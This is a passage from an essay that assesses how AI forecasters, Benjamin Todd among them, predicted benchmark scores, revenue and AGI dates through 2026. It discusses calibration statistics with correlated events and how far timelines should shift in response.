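Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that readers should have expected anything a leader promised in six months to take six to eighteen. If the same correction applied to a prediction of AGI in three years, AGI would arrive in three to nine years, a range that covers most of the disagreement between people with short and medium timelines.

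Several of the leaders' largest claims are still open. In 2025, Musk said that digital superintelligence would come that year or, "for sure", the next, so his forecast runs until the end of 2026. Anthropic expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Altman thought that AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

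Forecasts of small economic effects have done well. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on mostly as normal for a while, and he notes that most forecasters agreed. He sees no large effects on GDP or employment so far. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public worry, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

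Total employment and GDP rarely change much in eighteen months, so predicting no change would have scored just as well as these successful forecasts. Todd gave a significant chance to AGI by 2030 and still expected a normal economy in 2026. The outcome counts against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by now, but it doesn't distinguish people who expect AGI by 2030 from those who expect it by 2060.

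### Todd's comparison

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the last eighteen months, especially superforecasters and the public. He also scores his own forecasts, and he has an interest in the result. His 2025 article argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing the industry's hype. Finding that AI progressed even faster than he expected helps his case against those critics, although it also means admitting that his numbers were wrong.

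He acknowledges that the figures in his original article weren't formal forecasts, and he estimates that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. He has also scored five formal forecasts he made on LEAP. Three results fell within his stated ranges and two were far above them. If he meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the result, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer of the five results within range 26% of the time.

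Todd published the article in October 2026, before several of the forecasts came due at the end of December, and this timing skews the comparison. He can already count a forecast as too low if AI has passed it, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until its deadline. His own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. A comparison made after the deadlines would probably look a little less one-sided.

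The errors on FrontierMath and revenue are still too large for this to explain. But "almost everyone" is too strong, because respondents to the AI Digest survey, who had shorter timelines than most people, forecast most of the 2025 benchmarks accurately. Forecasters with enough interest in AI could get a year's progress about right, even if larger and more varied panels didn't.

Todd describes two mistakes in his forecasts. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged progress on tests where AI's scores were still low. If scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% suggests that the next score will be 8%, but someone who sees it as a gain of two points will expect 6%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts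 were more accurate afterwards.

### How little twenty questions can show

Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty independent events a 10% chance. If those probabilities are right, four or fewer of the events will happen 96% of the time. An observer might call the forecaster too cautious only if at least five happen, so an accurate forecaster would be unlikely to get that label.

If the true chance is 20%, the forecaster is wrong by a factor of two. There is still a 63% chance that four or fewer events happen, in which case the observer's test would miss the error.

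| True chance of each event | Twenty events: four or fewer happen | A hundred events: fifteen or fewer happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 96% |
| 20% | 63% | 13% |

With a hundred independent events and a limit of fifteen, the test would miss the same error only 13% of the time. No group of AI forecasters in this section has close to a hundred independent results. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions on all subjects, and Steinhardt's second year had two.

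The results are also far from independent, since one trend drives most of them. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a fast trend, in which each of the twenty events has a 42% chance of happening, and otherwise gives each only a 2% chance. The overall chance of each is

0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%.

If the forecaster is exactly right about all of this, five or more events will happen 19% of the time, compared with 4% if the events were independent. In the fast case, about eight of the twenty events would happen, and the forecaster would seem very inaccurate despite having made no mistake.

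Some of the experts Astral Codex Ten spoke to see the record since 2022 as "one big correlated failure". If they are right, forecasters were unlucky once, and the pace of AI progress may return to normal. Others think the usual method has stopped working. Superforecasters generally start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly for the present. In AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models, have done better.

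The first explanation works well for forecasts made at the same time, but it becomes harder to defend each year. Forecasters who missed in 2022 could see their mistake before they forecast 2023, and again before 2025, so a single surprise can't account for their repeated errors. But some groups did adjust successfully, and a trend that speeds up in 2024 can surprise people who had caught up with the old one. A method that works only after each change has become obvious isn't much help in forecasting a date decades away.

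AI forecasters have shared the human forecasters' bias towards slow progress, so they don't yet offer a way around it. Researchers told Astral Codex Ten that when such a system is told to assume fast timelines, it raises every AI-related estimate without really working out what that view implies.

### What the questions leave out

Organisers, like bettors, pick questions that are easy to score, and designers usually publish a benchmark when AI still does badly on it. A score that starts at 2% can rise much further than it can fall. Companies then train their models on similar problems, sometimes with staff assigned to raising a particular score. Forecasters therefore have many chances to underestimate AI. Far fewer questions ask whether AI can run a project for a month, because there is no agreed way to measure that.

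High scores also may not carry over to other work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how the industry hoped that training on mathematics and coding would make models better at messier tasks. Earlier training in following instructions had generalised surprisingly well. But during 2025, new models became much better at mathematics, logic and code without improving similarly elsewhere.

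Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, which METR built to track the automation of AI research, consists mostly of tidy tasks with quick feedback. A forecaster who predicted a score of 1.1 therefore predicted much more about performance on the benchmark than about the automation of AI research.

Revenue is the best available answer to this objection. Customers don't pay for benchmark scores, and the AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by far more than they did most of the scores. That suggests AI became useful faster than even enthusiasts expected. But revenue doesn't measure general ability either, because a product that helps programmers can earn tens of billions of dollars without being able to replace an accountant.

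### Should slow benchmark forecasts mean an earlier AGI date?

Someone in 2025 could have expected AGI in 2045 because they thought AI would need five years to master the hardest benchmarks and another fifteen to learn everything that benchmarks leave out, such as managing long projects and coping with unfamiliar situations. AI could then master the benchmarks in two years instead of five.

If the forecaster was wrong only about benchmarks, the second stage still takes fifteen years and the date moves from 2045 to 2042. If the forecaster was wrong about AI progress in general, the two stages are closely linked, so the second should shrink in the same proportion, from fifteen years to six, and the date moves to 2033. Someone who gives the close link a 30% chance should expect an average date of about 2039.

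The case for a large change is strongest if skill at programming and mathematics speeds up AI research, as Yudkowsky fears. Revenue has also beaten forecasts, which suggests that the surprise wasn't confined to tests. A forecaster who has underestimated progress several times in a row should suspect a common cause, such as treating an exponential trend as a straight line, that would distort long-range forecasts even more than short-range ones.

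People with early AGI dates haven't turned out to be better forecasters. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as quickly as people with short timelines do, but think the scores matter less. Ege Erdil was one of them in 2025, so a surprising score on FrontierMath gave him less reason to move his date than it gave someone who had expected benchmarks to stall.

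The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar for risk. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Most of those questions weren't about AI, and the result doesn't directly test forecasts of AGI dates, but it gives no support to the idea that readers can simply adopt the long-run views of the best short-run forecasters. Evidence about forecasting skill over longer periods is scarce for any subject. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one encouraging study, of forecasts made 25 years ahead, and it covers only people.

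LEAP's panelists gave their AGI dates in the spring of 2026, when they already knew about the surprises of 2025, and some had probably moved their dates earlier because of them. Readers who move the dates earlier again for the same reason could be correcting twice. The panelists may not have moved very far, since among the experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both waves, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the Technological Richter Scale. Of the rest, 15% gave a higher rating and 11% a lower one.

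On this evidence, a forecaster who badly underestimated progress on benchmarks should move their AGI date earlier by some years, but probably not in full proportion to the error. The correction should be larger for milestones that depend mostly on software, such as the Automated Coder, and smaller for definitions that require AI to do nearly every job. The forecaster should also raise the probability of AGI in the next few years by more than the change in the median suggests, because if benchmarks are closely linked to everything else, AGI would arrive very early.

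The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. It includes questions about labor force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. The forecasts will be about eight years old by then, and the results will show whether the people who were right about 2024 were also right about 2030.
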